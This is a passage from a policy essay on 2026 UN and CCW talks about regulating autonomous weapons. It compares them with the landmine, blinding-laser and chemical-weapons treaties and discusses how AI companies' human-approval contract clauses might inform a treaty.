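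On 29 October, both countries voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee against a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. It passed with 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, and China abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour.

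Support for the resolution probably overstates support for a treaty, since a government can vote for talks without knowing what terms it would accept. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

European governments differ mainly over how hard to push for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever all members could accept. Switzerland prefers a binding instrument and is willing to combine it with political commitments. Britain asked in September for a mandate with broad support and did not call for negotiations.

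Peru was one of about thirty states that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2020. In 2026 its ambassador chaired the committee that handled the subject, and so spoke mostly in a neutral role.

India's statement is the most relevant to industry refusals. Its ambassador said, "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided." India stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and its objection in advance suggests it thinks stigma could matter for autonomous weapons too.

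### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. The first would ban certain autonomous weapons, and the second would allow the others under conditions, such as limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

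The December draft and the ICRC's proposal differ on which weapons to ban in the first tier. The draft banned weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, but the laws of war already forbid those, so a government that believes its own weapons are lawful would give up nothing. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people.

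Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could probably use a drone that spends an hour searching five square kilometres for artillery, if no civilians were nearby and someone could call it off. The drone would become illegal if the army changed its software to search for soldiers. The elements agreed in September contain no such rule. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls weapons that target people a critical issue that governments have not addressed.

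A ban on targeting people is the closest these talks have to a clear rule, but it is less clear than the five criteria for cluster munitions. A well-designed drone's recognition model needs a label for "person" to avoid hitting bystanders, so an inspector who found that label could not conclude from it that the drone targets people.

A vague first tier can be useful, since the Oslo process also began with a vague promise. But in Oslo a majority could reject the exceptions governments asked for, whereas CCW members who dislike a restriction can refuse to agree to it.

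### Ways around the consensus rule

Article 8 of the CCW offers one way to start negotiations without Russia's or America's consent. A state proposes a new protocol in writing, and the secretary-general asks all members for their views. If a majority agrees, meaning at least 65 of the 128 members, he must call a conference that every state in the world may attend.

Enough states may already support negotiating a treaty. The campaign's paper reports that by August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The wider group, which includes non-members, had grown from over 40 states to over 70 by March (Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In September, Panama suggested that members explore Article 8.

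But states that are willing to negotiate may not be willing to outvote the United States. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them outside the convention, and South Korea said that separate efforts would weaken the common one. Article 8 is also unclear on whether the conference could adopt a protocol by vote, so the same argument might resume there.

Governments could instead start negotiations by majority vote in the General Assembly, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or set up a separate process like those in Ottawa and Oslo. Either route could produce a stricter treaty sooner, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join, and China, India and South Korea might not either.

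Staying in the CCW might not bring those countries in either, because a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The consensus rule also lets a government weaken a protocol it may never join. The better argument for staying is that countries such as Japan and South Korea, which have advanced industries and want everyone in one process, are more likely to join a CCW protocol than a breakaway treaty.

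### How well the comparison with mines holds up

Landmine campaigners had thousands of survivors who could describe what had happened to them, but there is no such group for autonomous weapons. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that the drones had been operating autonomously or that they had killed anyone. A person injured by a drone cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the wound does not show it. So even if autonomous weapons harm people, there may never be an event that makes them notorious, as the 2006 war in Lebanon did for cluster munitions within weeks.

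The September text has made the definition of an autonomous weapon better than it was a few years ago, but the definition still describes how a weapon works at a given moment, which also makes a ban easier to abandon. A country that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty needs months or years to build a production line, while an army with thousands of semi-autonomous drones could make them autonomous with a software update.

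Autonomous weapons differ from anti-personnel mines most in their military value. Retired generals said that armies could do without mines, but few officers would now say the same about autonomy, which keeps a drone useful when jamming cuts its radio link. Even the narrower ban on targeting people would deprive armies of a useful capability, because small drones attack individual soldiers as well as vehicles.

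Manufacturers' decisions to stop making cluster bombs are a poor model for AI companies, because almost every part of an autonomous weapon also has civilian uses, while cluster bombs have none.

Verification may be less of an obstacle than it looks. The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate and relies mostly on members' own reports and on outside researchers. For autonomous weapons, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep sealed electronic records of the human decision behind each attack and publish only a short code calculated from each record. If investigators later questioned an attack, the army would have to produce the record, and the code would no longer match if the record had been altered. The method cannot prove that an army recorded every attack, but it would be harder to cheat than a written promise.

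Rosert and Sauer draw on differences like these to argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied strategies that had worked against landmines and blinding lasers without adapting them. A ban on a category of weapon suits an object better than a function such as autonomy, so they favour a general duty to keep human control over the use of force. They also recommend relying less on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because better machines might be able to, and more on the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person. They doubt that the CCW is the right place to pursue this, and the November decision supports that doubt. Their warning about arguments that better technology could undermine applies equally to Anthropic's objection about reliability.

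### The norm that practice is already setting

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss see a deeper problem. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argue that standards of acceptable conduct also come from how armies design, test and operate weapons. Such norms can form without anyone announcing them or debating them in Geneva. Once enough armies have used a weapon in a certain way for long enough, that use starts to look normal and appropriate.

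Armies and navies have for decades used air defence systems with automated functions to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. As these systems became faster, the operator's role often shrank to watching a screen and having a few seconds to approve or cancel an attack. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews had relied on a system that misidentified the aircraft. Governments still count such brief supervision as human control.

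On this view, if diplomats agree on "human judgement and control" in 2028, practice may already have given the phrase a very permissive meaning. A weakness of this argument is that practice can also change after a shock, as it did for mines that armies had laid for half a century. But the argument explains why the delay favours governments that want no treaty.

Contracts are also a form of practice. Each time a supplier accepts or insists on a term, that term becomes a little more normal. Currently, far more suppliers accept "any lawful use" than insist on human approval of targets.

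### Blinding lasers

Supporters of an early ban usually cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because governments agreed to it before the weapon was widely used. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s. The ICRC then brought together eye doctors and military experts, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised American research programmes.

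Governments can evidently ban a weapon in advance without help from its makers, since no manufacturer seems to have refused on principle to develop blinding lasers or campaigned for the protocol that banned them. Lockheed Sanders worked on a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle until the Pentagon cancelled the project in October 1995. The Chinese manufacturer Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes at a distance of two or three kilometres.

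Conditions for banning blinding lasers were unusually favourable, though. The weapons offered armies little that bullets did not, and many soldiers thought going home blind would be worse than other injuries. The protocol also allowed useful lasers, including rangefinders and bomb-guidance devices, even if they sometimes damage people's eyes. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons that covered only software "specifically designed" for them would leave out general-purpose AI models. It is also too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are used, since Russia is already flying its V2U drone.

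### What the chemical industry did

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for AI companies. Chemical makers sold mostly to civilians, but many of their products could also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas.

The chemical industry had reasons to want a ban on chemical weapons. Iraq had used them throughout its war with Iran in the 1980s, making them partly with Western ingredients and equipment, and no large company wanted to be associated with that. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a treaty. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, then worked with negotiators on inspection rules that would protect trade secrets, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections.

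A refusal by two companies also played a small part. In 1990 the US Army needed thionyl chloride, an ordinary industrial chemical, to make a new nerve gas weapon. Occidental Chemical and Mobay, an American subsidiary of Bayer, refused to sell it because their policies ruled out supplying chemical weapons. Officials considered using the Defense Production Act to compel them, as Hegseth would later threaten to do with Anthropic. That June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons, so the government never had to decide whether to force the sale. The refusal had delayed production for a time, but the agreement resulted from superpower diplomacy, and the companies probably had little influence on it.

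The Chemical Weapons Convention solved the problem of dual use by defining weapons according to their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and amounts that suit that purpose. Companies declare what they make with the most relevant chemicals, and international inspectors visit their plants. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

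The chemical companies had two advantages over AI developers. They earned little or nothing from chemical weapons, whereas the Pentagon's spending on autonomy is growing quickly. Inspectors can also measure chemicals in a tank, while a company can copy a model in minutes without removing anything from the original server. Still, AI companies whose customers are mostly civilians could have the same incentive as the chemical industry, which supported rules that applied to everyone because they protected its main business.

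### What companies have said in Geneva

In August 2017 the founders of 116 AI and robotics companies from 26 countries wrote an open letter to CCW members. Clearpath's Ryan Gariepy signed first, and Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman also signed. The founders welcomed the new group of experts, offered technical advice and asked governments to find a way to protect everyone from these weapons, but did not propose specific rules.

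Companies have said much less since governments began drafting. When In den Bosch presented the experts' report in September 2026, he thanked the UN, the ICRC, civil society and academics, but did not mention industry. None of the leading American AI developers appears to have publicly supported a binding protocol at the November conference, though several say they oppose autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic would have trouble backing a permanent ban, since Amodei has said such weapons may prove critical to national defence. It could still support the second tier, which restricts weapons without banning them, and a first-tier ban on unpredictable weapons closely matches its own argument.

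### From a contract clause to a treaty clause

To influence the drafting, a refusal would first need to use the diplomats' own terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all word their limits differently. A company could instead use the September description. Its contract might say that the customer will not use the model to identify, select or attack a target unless a person has decided on that specific target and the time of the attack. Such a clause would also cover a model on a distant server that sends targets to a drone. Two years of disputes over what counts as a "specific target" would give the experts real cases, which they have mostly lacked.

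A human-approval clause has to be public to be useful in treaty talks. OpenAI published part of its agreement, whereas outsiders know Google's terms mainly from press reports. Publishing a limit on targeting reveals nothing about a particular operation. The United States and India both want the talks to include exchanges about national practice, and a defence ministry that buys AI under such a clause could report there that its forces can operate under it. Opponents would find this harder to dismiss than a company's statement, because CCW members take governments more seriously.

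Someone independent also has to check compliance, because developers often cannot see how the military uses their models. An auditor with a security clearance could examine a sample of records and publish only whether the customer had kept to the limit. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar compromise. A company can cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms if it shows inspectors in another way that it is complying. The military would have to agree to any audit, and the Pentagon is unlikely to. European and other governments that want a treaty could start with their own contracts.

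Governments could also use their budgets to make refusal less costly. EU members expected to spend about €381 billion on defence in 2025. If they spent a thousandth of that each year on AI from suppliers that accept the human-approval clause in all their military contracts, those suppliers would receive several times the annual value of the contract Anthropic lost. The clause would have to cover all of a supplier's military contracts, because otherwise a company could sell a restricted version to Austria and an unrestricted one to the Pentagon. Governments would have to accept fewer bidders and perhaps weaker products, at a time when several of them are rearming against Russia and some have just left the landmine treaty. Those that voted for negotiations in October have not yet shown that they would accept these drawbacks.
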